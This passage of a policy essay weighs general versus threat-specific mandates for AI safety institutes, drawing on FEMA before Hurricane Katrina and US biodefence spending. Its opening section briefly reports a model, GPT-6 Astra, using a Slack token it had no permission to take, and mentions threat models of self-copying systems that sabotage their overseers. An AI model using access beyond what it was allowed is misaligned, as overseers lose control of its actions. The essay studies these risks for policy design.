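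One reply is to define a named threat such as loss of control broadly. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that a Senate bill on AI risk evaluation counts a system as out of control if it acts against its instructions, breaks its developers' rules, operates beyond its intended scope or subverts oversight. That would cover GPT-6 Astra's use of a Slack token it had no permission to take, as well as an escape from a laboratory. But it would also cover many ordinary software faults, and an institute would have to decide which of them deserved its time.

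A better answer is to divide the work. The core would measure how often models exceed their instructions across many settings, and every specialist team would use the results. A small separate team would study severe loss of control as a named threat, with its own threat models for systems that copy themselves or sabotage their overseers. UK AISI already divides its work in roughly this way.

Naming a threat also helps politically, because a budget office would find a named item harder to cut than research an institute's scientists chose for themselves. So a government that worries about misalignment should probably put loss of control on its list of named threats, even if the general core does most of the work on it.

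### Money for the core

Specialist teams have obvious backers in government. The National Cyber Security Centre wants hacking results, and a health or defence ministry wants biology results, but no agency has the same need for research into how models behave in general. After an alarming event, new money is also likely to go to the danger in the headlines. The Institute for Progress's cheaper version of the American institute likewise gives priority to tests for named threats. If a mixed institute always cut general research first, it would in practice become a threat-specific institute, regardless of its founding text.

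A government could respond by reserving a fixed share of the institute's budget for the core and barring the director from moving that money without telling the legislature. The Federation of American Scientists' plan already sets a share of staff for technical research, though as part of an institute's design and not as a legal minimum. Specialist teams could also pay the core for its services, so that some of any extra money for hacking tests would go to shared tools.

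Protected money can still go to the wrong work. A director under pressure could book the upkeep of hacking simulations as "shared infrastructure" and report that the core was fully funded. To prevent this, the mandate could name a few things the core must do each year, such as testing every major model's behaviour in a minimum number of ordinary work settings and publishing the results. Fixed shares can also be too rigid. If a model with Mythos's hacking skills appeared tomorrow, an institute might want to move nearly all its staff to testing it for a month, so the rule would need an emergency exception with an end date.

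A more basic problem for small institutes is a lack of staff. The American institute had about a dozen staff in 2024, so a core and two specialist teams would have had about four people each. Such an institute would do better to put its own staff in the core and borrow specialists from other agencies, much as the American institute does through its TRAINS taskforce. If it kept running its own general tests between projects with those agencies, they would have less control over its priorities.

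### Revising the list

Lists of AI dangers have changed quickly. In 2024, four senators proposed federal oversight to address biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, according to the Office of Senator Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. Two years later, the November framework included loss of control. Company lists have moved in the same direction. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute described Meta's method as defining catastrophic outcomes first and then working out what could cause them. The most urgent outcomes Meta identified involved cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* also names loss of control.

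Many of the American state bills and international rules compared in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* already require developers to have a safety framework and keep it current. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), an industry report, describes agreement on several dangers, including weapons of mass destruction and advanced cyber threats, and notes that developers also research unknown or emerging risks. A government institute could have a similar duty to review its list of threats, but most mandates now in force set no deadline for doing so.

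A yearly review of the list of threats would be a start, but the list can go out of date in weeks, so some events should also trigger a review. These could include a serious incident that fits no existing threat model or a sudden jump in a general capability. The heads of the specialist teams shouldn't run the review alone, because work on any new danger would compete with their own for money. Outside scientists could propose additions, as the EU's panel can through its alerts, and the institute would have to publish its reasons for accepting or refusing them.

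The same review has to be able to remove items or reduce the effort spent on them. If the list only grows, each team's share of the budget shrinks until none can do a proper trial. Removing a danger from the list is politically risky, because the official who drops it will be blamed if it later causes harm. The review should therefore have to compare every item, old and new, against the same budget.

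Adding a danger to the list also takes time, and somebody has to investigate it before anyone can write a threat model. The institute could keep a tenth of its testers free for this. At UK AISI, which has about 100 technical staff, that would be about ten people, enough to follow up a strange result for a few months. At the American institute in 2024, it would have been one person.

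## The US turn from natural hazards to terrorism, and Hurricane Katrina

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), whose emergency plans offer a model for a mixed mandate, has changed its priorities several times. It spent much of the 1980s preparing for nuclear war, turned to natural disasters in the 1990s, and in 2003 joined a new department whose main concern was terrorism. Two years later, Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans. More than 1,500 people died, and tens of thousands along the Gulf Coast went without essentials for almost a week, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Hurricane Katrina* (2006).

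Many emergency managers blamed the failures during Hurricane Katrina on the government's concentration on terrorism, while others blamed poor leaders, weak levees and a shortage of bus drivers in the city. The case is unusually well documented because congressional auditors had measured the shift in priorities and published their findings 18 days before the storm.

### From nuclear war to hurricanes

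President Carter created FEMA in 1979. According to *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), the House report on Katrina, one of the main reasons was to link preparedness, response and mitigation in one organisation. Mitigation means reducing damage in advance, for example through stricter building codes. But FEMA also inherited the country's civil defence programme, which took priority under President Reagan. Its planners worked on evacuating cities before a Soviet attack and keeping the government running after one, and much of this work was secret.

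Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in August 1992 and caused $43.7 billion of damage in 2005 prices, a record until Katrina. Help came late because officials at first wrongly assumed that the storm had spared the most populated areas. The National Academy of Public Administration, which advises Congress on how agencies work, called FEMA "a patient in triage" and told the president and Congress to treat it or let it die. *The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA)*, a chapter of the Senate's Katrina report, lists the problems the academy saw: neglect by Congress and the White House, a fragmented legal charter, irregular funding and political appointees of uneven quality.

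President Clinton appointed James Lee Witt, who had run the emergency office in Arkansas, to lead FEMA. Witt cut back the agency's national-security work and organised it around all-hazards planning, which uses the same basic functions for any disaster. In 1994 the academy called Witt's appointment the "greatest plus" for the agency. A 2000 study from George Mason University's Mercatus Center found major improvement in its performance and cost-effectiveness.

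Witt changed the agency's priorities and the quality of its managers at the same time, and either could explain its recovery in the 1990s. The recovery therefore doesn't prove that a broad mandate works better than a narrow one.

Some of the later decline also began before the attacks of September 2001, because the new Bush administration wanted a smaller federal role in disasters for reasons unrelated to terrorism. Witt's FEMA had started Project Impact, which helped communities reduce disaster damage in advance. The administration proposed to end it in a budget outline published on 28 February 2001, the same day an earthquake shook Seattle, one of the programme's first cities. In May, FEMA's new director, Joe Allbaugh, told Congress that many people feared disaster aid had become "an oversized entitlement program" and that states and localities should again take the leading role.

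### FEMA joins the Department of Homeland Security

The idea of putting FEMA into a security department also came before the attacks. In March 2001 the Hart-Rudman commission, which Congress had set up to study national security, recommended a homeland security agency with FEMA as its "necessary core". The commission wanted this agency to plan for natural as well as man-made crises.

Congress largely followed that advice in the Homeland Security Act of 2002, which merged 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). FEMA kept its name and its legal responsibility for every kind of major disaster. Two presidential directives in 2003 told DHS to take an all-hazards approach, though the second also called for special emphasis on terrorism. FEMA's written mandate therefore stayed general, but its focus narrowed through decisions about which office would control which work.

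President Bush had proposed giving all terrorism preparedness to FEMA. Congress instead gave it to the Office for Domestic Preparedness, which came from the Justice Department and had close ties to the police. The Heritage Foundation notes that this office went into the new department's border and transportation directorate, away from FEMA. In September 2003 Tom Ridge, the first homeland security secretary, proposed moving most grants for states and localities there too. Michael Brown, who ran FEMA, warned that the separation could lead to "an ineffective and uncoordinated response". Ridge overruled him and moved the grants in January 2004.

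Ridge's successor, Michael Chertoff, announced in July 2005 that FEMA would lose the rest of its preparedness work. The decision took effect in October, after Katrina, though critics often cite it as a cause of the failures during the storm. The transfer of grants in 2004 is a much more likely cause.

FEMA had helped write and rehearse state plans because it controlled the grants. Bruce Baughman, Alabama's emergency director, told senators that without that control "the only time we see the FEMA staff is when we have a disaster". Harvard professors Herman Leonard and Arnold Howitt warned of a mismatch between what one office had prepared and what another would try to do in an emergency.

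Ridge and Chertoff had a serious argument that preparedness for terrorism needs people whom FEMA did not employ, since police and intelligence officers can sometimes stop a terrorist attack but nobody can stop a hurricane. The International Association of Fire Chiefs welcomed Chertoff's plan for a single preparedness office. But a law-enforcement team could have joined FEMA's existing work with the states, as Bush originally proposed.

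### Fifteen scenarios and 36 capabilities

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, studied the new system from May 2004 to May 2005 for its report *Homeland Security* (2005). Auditors reviewed plans and budgets and interviewed state emergency managers and officials from 69 local emergency departments in ten states. The departments were not a random sample, so their answers cannot be generalised to the whole country.

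DHS had used scenarios to work out what the country's emergency services should be able to do:

1. The White House's Homeland Security Council wrote 15 scenarios for large disasters.
2. DHS listed the tasks that each scenario would require and merged the lists into one of more than 1,600 tasks.
3. With state and local officials, it picked out about 300 critical tasks, such as those needed to save lives.
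4. It grouped these into 36 "target capabilities", such as search and rescue.

Twelve of the 15 scenarios were attacks. They included a nuclear bomb, a radiological device, anthrax, plague, contaminated food, foot-and-mouth disease, several chemical weapons, ordinary explosives and a cyberattack. The other three were an earthquake, a major hurricane and an influenza pandemic. The list did not include floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster.

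Some local officials and outside experts objected that the selection did not reflect risk. DHS replied that it had never meant the scenarios as a ranking. The council had left out disasters that emergency services already handled well, or whose demands another scenario would cover. Officials had long records of natural disasters to plan from but none for terrorism. They compared consequences because they could not estimate the probability of an attack.

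This is a reasonable defence of the scenarios as a planning tool. Planning around twelve attack scenarios does little harm if the resulting capabilities are also useful in a flood, and most of them were. GAO judged that 30 of the 36 capabilities applied to both attacks and natural or accidental disasters, and DHS agreed. The 30 included all 21 capabilities for response and all three for recovery. Of the six specific to terrorism, five were for prevention, such as analysing intelligence, and one was for protecting critical infrastructure.

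The response to the 2001 attack on the Pentagon illustrates the overlap. One expert described it to the auditors as five familiar routines: a plane crash, a building fire, a collapsed structure, a crime scene and crowd control. DHS's analysis found that about 80% of the necessary tasks would arise whatever the scenario. Asked about response, 37 of 54 local departments said that terrorism and other disasters called for similar or very similar work. Asked about prevention, 29 of 52 said the work was more different than similar.

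It is easy to read too much into the figure of 30 out of 36, because GAO counted kinds of work without weighing them by cost or difficulty. "Evacuation" is one capability on the list, but emptying an office district after a chlorine leak is a different job from moving 100,000 people without cars out of a city before a storm. The same caution would apply to any similar count for AI tests. Relying on the count also means assuming that money for a shared capability buys something useful in both cases.

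### Where the money went

In fiscal year 2005, Congress provided about $3.3 billion in DHS grants for emergency services. GAO reported that almost three of every four dollars went to programmes explicitly for terrorism. The share is about 71% when calculated from the amounts GAO lists.

| Grant programme, fiscal year 2005 | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| State Homeland Security Grants | about $1.1 billion | Terrorism |
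| Urban Area Security Initiative | $885 million | Terrorism |
| Law Enforcement Terrorism Prevention | $400 million | Terrorism |
| Assistance to Firefighters | $715 million | All hazards |
| Emergency Management Performance Grants | $180 million | All hazards |
| Other programmes | $65 million | All hazards |

The two largest programmes had grown from about $109 million and $21 million in 2001. All-hazards grants had also grown, though more slowly, so terrorism money did not simply replace money for natural disasters. But for 2006, the administration proposed raising funding for the terrorism programmes to about $2.6 billion and cutting the firefighters' grants to $500 million.

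Much of this was Congress's choice. The laws behind the three largest programmes required recipients to spend the money on terrorism, and DHS wrote its guidance to match. Of the 39 departments that answered a question about DHS's training, exercises and grants, 31 disagreed that these focused on all hazards. Officials in ten departments pointed out that they were far more likely to face a hurricane, flood or wildfire than an attack with weapons of mass destruction. Many preferred equipment with more than one use, partly because their staff would stay familiar with it, and one official did not want equipment to sit unused.

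GAO's overall judgement was milder than these complaints. It found that DHS's main plans supported an all-hazards approach and that local officials could often use terrorism grants for other emergencies. It criticised DHS more sharply for having no strategy based on risk. DHS had awarded $11.3 billion over four years, but nobody could easily tell what the money had achieved because there were no comparable standards of performance.

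Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005), published the month after GAO's report, said that the department's response to Katrina might have been predicted from what local officials had told the auditors.

### Boats, radios and response teams

The House inquiry found several places where the rules on terrorism affected daily work. Alabama took part in about 50 training exercises a year, and state officials said federal funding restrictions meant almost all of them had to involve a terrorist threat. This may have done less damage than it seems, since an exercise about a chemical attack can also test an evacuation plan, and the committee thought the weapon in such exercises might be "little more than pretext".

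New Orleans had a more serious complaint. Terry Ebbert, the city's director of homeland security, asked to spend grant money on cheap aluminium boats so that police and firefighters could rescue people trapped by floods, but his request was refused. This is the clearest example of a narrow mandate blocking equipment that was soon needed during Katrina. It is still a small example, since the city could have bought the boats with its own money, and the inquiry did not estimate how many people they would have saved.

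DHS officials answered that cities misread the rules. Suzanne Mencer, a former head of the Office for Domestic Preparedness, said that grants could pay for natural disaster equipment if it would also be useful in an attack. Another former official, Tim Beres, said that in 2004 the grants had paid for more than $1 billion of such equipment, including $925 million for communications and $140 million for chemical protection suits. The suits were of little use in the New Orleans flood. The communications money was for "interoperable" systems, which let different services talk to each other, but Chertoff told the House committee that interoperability had not been the problem in Katrina. Wind, flooding and power cuts had knocked out the systems. Responders need communications in both attacks and hurricanes, but the systems can fail for different reasons in each.

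FEMA's own response teams had declined too. Its national teams, which direct federal work at a disaster, once had 125 to 175 members, but by 2005 each had about 25. The team sent to New Orleans was new and had never trained together. In June 2004, FEMA's senior field coordinators had warned Brown that the teams had "zero funding for training, exercises, or team equipment". The urban search-and-rescue teams could not rescue people from water.

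A focus on terrorism does not fully explain this, since a government that was serious about terrorism should have wanted to keep the national teams. They trained more often in the period after the attacks than before, and a team that can manage the aftermath of a bombing is also valuable in a hurricane. The teams suffered because their funding dried up in the following years, while grants to states and cities for terrorism stayed far above their 2001 level.

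FEMA was also understaffed. When Katrina struck, it had about 2,500 permanent positions and roughly 500 vacancies, and eight of its ten regional directors were acting. Brown claimed that joining DHS had cost the agency 14.8% of its operating budget. The department's finance chief, Andrew Maner, disputed this and attributed most of the reductions to start-up costs and functions that had moved elsewhere. Neither inquiry fully settled the argument, but DHS did refuse FEMA's fiscal 2004 request for $100 million to plan for catastrophes.

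### Hurricane Pam

Officials knew before Katrina that a hurricane could destroy New Orleans, so they did not need a better list of threats to identify the danger. In September 1998 Hurricane Georges headed toward Louisiana and turned away at the last moment. State officials, FEMA's regional office and the Army Corps of Engineers then began to plan for a direct hit. They concluded that a slow Category 3 hurricane would be enough to cause a catastrophe, because much of the city lies below sea level and its levees would trap the floodwater.

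The Senate report's chapter *Hurricane Pam* describes how the planning took years to start properly. Louisiana asked FEMA for money in August 2000 and got no response at the time. After Allbaugh took an interest, a contractor began gathering information in late 2001. The project then repeatedly stalled and restarted because of budget problems, disagreements about its scope and the reassignment of FEMA staff to homeland security. Money for the main work arrived in March 2004, and officials had to spend it by the end of September. With so little time, they reversed the usual order and used an exercise to write the plan.

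In July 2004 more than 300 people from federal, state, local and voluntary organisations spent eight days planning the response to a fictional storm called Hurricane Pam. In the scenario, 67,000 people died, flooding spread throughout New Orleans, hundreds of thousands of people were displaced, and hospital generators failed before anyone could move the patients. By early August the contractor had turned the discussions into a 120-page draft plan.

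To save money, the organisers had dropped six subjects, including evacuation before the storm. FEMA witnesses told the Senate committee that other studies already covered evacuation and that limited funds were better spent on the aftermath. Senator Susan Collins, who chaired the committee, emphasised the budget more. Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006) reports her saying that the states had wanted to simulate an evacuation from a storm that breached the levees, but that cutbacks had left them with a milder storm and no evacuation.

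A follow-up session planned for September 2004 was postponed because FEMA could not find $15,000 for travel. Participants discussed transport in late July 2005. They judged the transport planning less than 10% complete and proposed having 600 buses and 1,200 drivers ready 50 hours before a storm made landfall. New Orleans had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers, and no level of government arranged the remaining buses and drivers. The contractor delivered a hurried draft of the transport plan on 27 August, two days before Katrina made landfall in Louisiana.

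The exercise did help. Officials across FEMA consulted the draft plan as the storm approached. Rescue crews used one of the plan's methods, taking people to the nearest dry ground so that others could move them on to medical screening. State and local officials told senators that ideas from Pam had limited the damage, although the Senate committee thought the rescue method had only half worked.

Katrina offers no simple lesson about mandates, because Pam was itself a threat-specific exercise, built around one kind of storm and one city. Officials needed that detail, since an all-hazards plan would not have told them how many residents had no car or how long the water would stay. A major hurricane was also among the 15 national scenarios. So a storm like Katrina was a named danger with a good threat model, and officials failed to finish the work that followed from it. The turn to terrorism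 delayed that work by diverting staff, and FEMA officials also blamed charges that DHS imposed on their budget. But the first request for money had gone unanswered a year before the attacks.

### How far the turn to terrorism was to blame

The department's own inspector general, Richard Skinner, supported the critics. WUNC's *Report slams homeland response to Katrina* (2006) summarised his finding that a focus on terrorism had left DHS unable to deal with the aftermath of Katrina. Kathleen Tierney, who directed the Natural Hazards Center at the University of Colorado, told the Senate committee that DHS had made two crucial, if understandable, mistakes in responding to terrorism. It had abandoned the principle that the same organisation should manage mitigation, preparedness, response and recovery, and it had failed to put all-hazards preparedness into practice.

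William Waugh, in *The Political Costs of Failure in the Katrina and Rita Disasters* (2006), connected the poor response to the priority officials had given terrorism. Thomas Birkland, in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009), argued that the September 11 attacks had not shown a need to rebuild emergency management from the top. In his view, the reforms weakened the country's ability to handle natural disasters, partly because they imposed a centralized command system that did not fit how local emergency managers work.

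In April 2005, Dave Liebersbach, president of the association of state emergency directors, told a House subcommittee that the response to the four hurricanes of 2004 had succeeded because of older programmes. If a similar season came in five years, he said, "we will fail the way we are going". Katrina struck less than five months later. Liebersbach's forecast is better evidence than explanations offered after the hurricane, although emergency managers also had an interest in getting the grants back.

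The main rival explanation is poor leadership. Brown had spent about ten years as a commissioner of the International Arabian Horse Association and had little experience of emergencies before joining FEMA in 2001. Most of his immediate staff had none, and several FEMA leaders came from political campaigns. Eric Tolbert, who directed FEMA's response division until early 2005, said of the political appointees at the top, "that's what killed us". Managers with decades of experience worked below them, so the agency still had some expertise. Brown also saw many of the problems and warned the White House and DHS that FEMA was not ready for a catastrophe, but he generally failed to get the money or staff to fix them.

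The Senate committee found no evidence that FEMA's move into DHS was itself the problem. It blamed later decisions by the department's leaders, including the separation of preparedness from response. David Walker, the head of GAO, pointed out that the Coast Guard was also in DHS, and thought FEMA's success would depend more on its leadership and resources than on its place in the government. This is a stronger defence of the merger than of the focus on terrorism, which led to some of the decisions the committee criticised.

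Other failures had little to do with FEMA's priorities. The levees around New Orleans were not built for the most severe hurricanes, and several bodies shared responsibility for operating and maintaining them, according to the House Select Committee. No emergency agency could have prevented the flooding after the levees gave way. The city, the state and the federal government all shared responsibility for the missing buses. The size of the storm mattered too. FEMA's field coordinators thought it could manage small and medium-sized disasters but had never organised itself for very large ones. In some respects its response to Katrina was larger than any it had mounted before.

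The response to Hurricane Andrew in 1992 had many of the same failures as the response to Katrina, including slow recognition of the damage and weak leadership, even though FEMA was then independent and terrorism was a minor concern. Defenders of DHS can cite this to show that FEMA's problems were older than the department. Critics can reply that FEMA had also neglected natural disasters before Andrew, because it was focused on preparing for nuclear war. Both are partly right, so the comparison cannot show how much of the blame belongs to a narrow focus and how much to bad management.

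The turn to terrorism seems to have made the federal response worse, but not to have caused most of the disaster. The evidence is strongest that it weakened FEMA's ties with the states and took time and staff from planning for New Orleans. The evidence that it led to the decline of the response teams is only suggestive, because the budget decisions had several motives. A department focused on terrorism might have done much better with experienced leaders and funded teams, while a FEMA focused on hurricanes but run by the same leaders would probably still have struggled with a storm of this size.

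### Reputation and votes

Witt's reforms lasted only as long as politicians supported them. In *FEMA and the Prospects for Reputation-Based Autonomy* (2006), the political scientist Patrick Roberts argues that an agency known for doing a particular job well gains some freedom from political interference, because politicians want to share the credit. FEMA rose by earning that reputation through its work on natural disasters. After 2001 the government's main concern was terrorism, where FEMA had no comparable record, so its old reputation gave it little protection.

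Roberts's account weakens the case that FEMA succeeded in the 1990s because its mandate was broad. "All hazards" was the official principle, but FEMA became good at one family of dangers that occurred often enough for the public to notice. An agency with a truly general mandate may find it harder to build a reputation, especially if it succeeds by preventing things from happening.

Voters also give politicians a reason to favor disaster relief over preparedness. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, 2009) compared election returns with federal disaster spending and found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparedness. Yet it estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in later damage.

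This helps explain why FEMA could not find $15,000 for a planning session about a widely expected storm, but not why billions of dollars were available to prepare for terrorism. A likely reason is that the public had just seen an attack, so this spending looked like a response to a real threat.

### The 2006 reform and FEMA today

After the inquiries, some members of Congress wanted to make FEMA independent again. The Senate committee opposed this because the country would then have separate systems for natural disasters and terrorism, although many of the preparations are the same. The most significant change *Hurricane Katrina* proposed was a stronger FEMA that could, for the first time, prepare for and respond to a catastrophe of Katrina's size.

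Congress passed the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act in the autumn of 2006. The act kept FEMA inside DHS as a distinct body and gave it back most of the preparedness work, including the grants. It also barred the secretary from substantially reducing FEMA's functions without a new law. The administrator must have experience of emergency management and at least five years of executive leadership, and can advise the president directly. The large terrorism grants continued under FEMA's management. FEMA therefore had something close to a mixed mandate, with responsibility for common preparations and separate money for a named threat.

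FEMA still reports on preparedness for all hazards. According to its *2024 National Preparedness Report*, communities had rated cyberattacks the most likely threat every year since 2019. In 2023, four natural hazards (earthquakes, hurricanes, tornadoes and floods) were among the five dangers they said would strain their services most. The report also warns that AI could make it easier for people without expertise to obtain or use biological and chemical weapons. This process lets national planners add a new danger without dropping the old ones, and it keeps likelihood separate from severity, which the 15 scenarios did not.

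The 2006 act could not guarantee that FEMA would have the staff or political support to do its work. David Richardson, the agency's acting head in 2025, tried to eliminate it. He now says that the administration has abandoned that aim (Hersher, 2026, *Inside the failed mission to eliminate FEMA*). Cameron Hamilton arrived on 10 August 2026 as the first permanent administrator of President Trump's second term (Frank, 2026, *FEMA overhaul now likely as agency gets new leader backed by Congress*). By then, FEMA had gone more than a year and a half without a permanent administrator, the post that the 2006 act was meant to strengthen.

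The agency is now rebuilding, but states do not know how much disaster aid to expect, according to *FEMA’s future looks clearer. Disaster aid is still uncertain* (Brown, 2026). CBS News' *New analysis warns FEMA overhaul would make disaster aid harder to access* (2026) describes a proposal by a Trump-appointed panel to shift more of the burden to state and local agencies. A leaked FEMA memorandum called for winding down routine disaster aid within six months. In *Last Chance*, Richardson (2026) welcomed the idea but doubted it would happen. He would also cut headquarters staff from about 6,000 to no more than 1,000, which he considers enough for the tasks the law requires.

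Most of this argument is about who pays after a disaster, not FEMA's legal duty to prepare for all hazards, but the two are hard to separate in practice. The years before Katrina showed that an agency can keep a general legal duty while losing the staff, grants and training it needs to carry it out.

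## Bioterrorism spending and public health preparedness

Public health officials began to focus on terrorism at about the same time as FEMA. In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to news offices and two senators, killing five people and infecting 17 others. The federal government then spent tens of billions of dollars on defences against biological attack. Some of what it bought worked against only one germ and didn't help in the next pandemic, but the laboratories and a smallpox vaccine helped in natural outbreaks.

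### The money and the list

In January 2002 President Bush signed a $2.9 billion bioterrorism spending bill. According to *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, $1.1 billion of this was for preparedness, disease surveillance, computer networks and helping hospitals cope with a surge of patients. Another $4.6 billion followed in June for stocks of medicines and vaccines and for water-system inspections, according to *Chemical or Biological Terrorist Attacks*. The Project BioShield Act of 2004 paid for drugs and vaccines against likely weapons, and *Anthrax revisited* puts spending under it at $5.6 billion over a decade.

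*The Role of Genomics in the Identification, Prediction, and Prevention* estimates total biodefence spending at close to $50 billion from 2001 to 2009, and *The pharmaceuticalisation of security* estimates it at around $79 billion over a longer period. Neither total shows how narrow the spending was, because "biodefence" could include basic research on many kinds of microbe.

BioShield was much more restrictive, because its money can only support work on threats that the Department of Homeland Security has formally judged to be material. The *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) from ASPR, the federal health department's preparedness agency, lists ten biological ones: anthrax, botulism, Ebola, Marburg, smallpox, plague, tularemia, typhus, glanders and melioidosis. Pandemic influenza has a separate budget. *Beyond the List* points out that official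 lists of dangerous germs concentrate on those from old state weapons programmes or already known to be dangerous in nature, so they cannot include a truly new one.

The government keeps many of the drugs and vaccines in the Strategic National Stockpile, which Congress created under another name in 1999. A 2002 law defined the stockpile's purpose as protecting health in "a bioterrorist attack or other public health emergency" (Kuiken and Gottron, *The Strategic National Stockpile*, 2023). So the stockpile, like FEMA, had a general mandate on paper.

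### The smallpox campaign

Smallpox no longer occurs naturally, but officials feared that terrorists or a hostile state might have the virus. On 13 December 2002 Bush announced a plan to vaccinate soldiers and volunteers from the health services. The civilian plan had three phases, described in the Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005):

1. About 500,000 members of health response teams would receive the vaccine within 30 days.
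2. The programme would expand to as many as 10 million health workers, police officers, firefighters and other emergency staff.
3. From 2004, members of the public who insisted could have a newer vaccine.

In two surveys of health workers in late 2002, mostly emergency department staff, 61% and 73% said they would accept vaccination. The campaign began on 24 January 2003 and was soon vaccinating 3,000 to 5,000 people a week. In late March, three people died of heart attacks within about three weeks of vaccination. Later research found no evidence that the vaccine had raised the risk of heart attacks, but doctors also saw cases of heart inflammation that were probably connected to the vaccine. By the end of April, only a few hundred people a week were volunteering. Congress did not provide compensation for people injured by the vaccine until that month.

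The civilian programme had vaccinated 39,579 people against smallpox by 31 July 2004, according to committee figures in *Neurologic adverse events associated with smallpox vaccination in the United States*. That was about 8% of the first phase's target. The armed forces, which could make vaccination compulsory, had vaccinated more than 450,000 people by August 2003 (PBS, 2003).

The volunteers' reluctance was reasonable. Meltzer (2003), in *Risks and Benefits of Preexposure and Postexposure Smallpox Vaccination*, compared the danger of the vaccine with the danger of an attack. If there were a 1-in-10 chance of an attack that caused 1,000 initial cases in a population of 280 million, an average person's chance of being one of those cases would be about 1 in 2.8 million, lower than the risk of a serious reaction to the vaccine. Health workers faced more danger from smallpox because they would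 treat the patients, but Meltzer calculated that vaccinating them in advance made sense only if the chance of such an attack was above 1 in 1,000 and their own chance of contact with an infectious patient was above 1 in 100.

Officials never gave health workers figures like these. They said there was no sign of an imminent attack but did not release the security assessment behind the policy. The Institute of Medicine's committee concluded that the people carrying out the campaign never received a full explanation and remained sceptical. An AI safety institute with a classified threat model could have similar trouble persuading a developer to delay a release.

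The campaign may still have done some good, since some hospitals that declined to vaccinate trained their staff to deal with smallpox. But nobody systematically measured whether the country had become better prepared. In August 2003 the committee's chair, Brian Strom, urged officials to shift their attention from vaccination to "preparedness in general".

### The microbiologists' letter

In 2005 more than 700 microbiologists signed an open letter to the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. They complained that money to study a few possible biological weapons was drawing research away from germs that made far more people ill. NIH answered that the biodefence money was new and had not come out of other microbiology budgets. This didn't fully answer the complaint, because scientists and laboratories can move to a new subject even if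 nobody cuts the budget for the old one.

The research did have wider benefits. Biodefence money helped pay for centres that sequenced the genomes of dangerous microbes, and *The Role of Genomics* credits this funding with helping scientists sequence representatives of most major human, animal and plant pathogens. Scientists who study ordinary infections can use the same methods and databases. The letter's complaint therefore applies more to grants for studying the details of one unlikely weapon than to biodefence research as a whole.

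### Anthrax vaccine and masks

The stockpile's purchases are the clearest case of narrow spending. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2022) found that the health department committed about $4.8 billion to them in fiscal years 2015 to 2021, not counting COVID-19 relief money. Nearly $3.5 billion of that was for anthrax and smallpox, while about $6 million, or 0.1% of the total, was for personal protective equipment such as masks and gowns.

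During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, the stockpile sent out more than 85 million N95 masks, which filter out most airborne particles, according to the news organisation ProPublica. Officials did not replace most of them, and in December 2019 the stockpile held 12.6 million. *At the Epicenter of COVID-19* estimates that in March 2020 the stockpile held about 1% of the N95 and surgical masks the country needed.

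Congress was partly responsible. After swine flu, the Obama administration requested $655 million to replenish the stockpile, and Congress provided $534 million. ProPublica calculated that the stockpile would have received $321 million more by the end of Obama's presidency if funding had stayed at its 2010 level. But the administration also proposed a cut for 2013. When a congressman asked how the cut could not affect preparedness, the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, replied that officials would prioritize replacing expiring products such as smallpox vaccines and anthrax treatments.

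Tight budgets don't fully explain the shortage. If masks had cost a dollar each, replacing all 85 million would have taken about 2% of what the government spent on anthrax and smallpox products between 2015 and 2021.

Officials had practical reasons to favor anthrax and smallpox products over masks. One anthrax vaccine expires after four years and a smallpox antiviral after seven, so the government has to keep replacing them. These products have almost no private buyers, and a manufacturer may close its production line if the government stops buying. Four products from one company accounted for $1.7 billion of the purchases that GAO examined. Masks are normally easy to buy, so it made sense to store what the market would not supply. This reasoning no longer held when hospitals everywhere needed masks at once.

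A 2021 *New York Times* investigation reached a harsher conclusion. It found that the financial interests of companies such as Emergent BioSolutions largely drove the stockpile's budget decisions, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *US to audit Strategic National Stockpile after New York Times investigation*. Nearly half the annual budget over the previous decade had gone to Emergent's anthrax vaccines. Both explanations can be true, since a company that depends on one customer has a strong reason to lobby it.

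HeraldNet's *Anthrax shots are going to waste, GAO reports* describes an earlier audit that found more than 520,000 expired doses of anthrax vaccine, worth $12 million, and recommended a joint inventory with the Defense Department. Before COVID-19, the official in charge of the stockpile increased purchases of anthrax vaccine and stopped a $35 million project for a machine that could make 1.5 million N95 masks a day, according to The Week's *Trump official in charge of national stockpile bet big on smallpox*.

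Each year, experts from several agencies were supposed to compare the stockpile's contents with current threats, which should have given officials a chance to correct the balance. But the health department reorganised the group in 2017, after complaints that it took too long to decide, and completed no reviews for 2017 to 2019. The reviews that did take place changed little. GAO found that most recommended products and quantities were the same in 2015 and 2021, which officials attributed to manufacturers' need for stable demand. A mixed mandate for AI institutes could have the same problem, because a duty to review a list of threats does not guarantee that anyone will change it.

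### What was useful in later outbreaks

A single-agent product works against one germ, while a platform is a tool, method or team that people can use against many germs, including new ones. Before the swine flu pandemic, many governments had stockpiled vaccine against H5N1 bird flu, along with syringes, vials and protective equipment. The pandemic virus was a type of H1N1, and *Pandemic Influenza Vaccines* recounts that governments could not use the H5N1 vaccine but did use the equipment. A vaccine trains the immune system to recognise particular features of a germ, whereas a syringe can deliver any injected vaccine.

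Some products fall between these two categories. The viruses that cause smallpox and mpox are closely related, and a vaccine against one can protect against the other. When mpox spread in 2022, the United States distributed smallpox vaccines from its stockpile. One of the vaccines, JYNNEOS, was newer than the one used in the 2003 campaign. ASPR now plans to replace the doses used in the outbreak.

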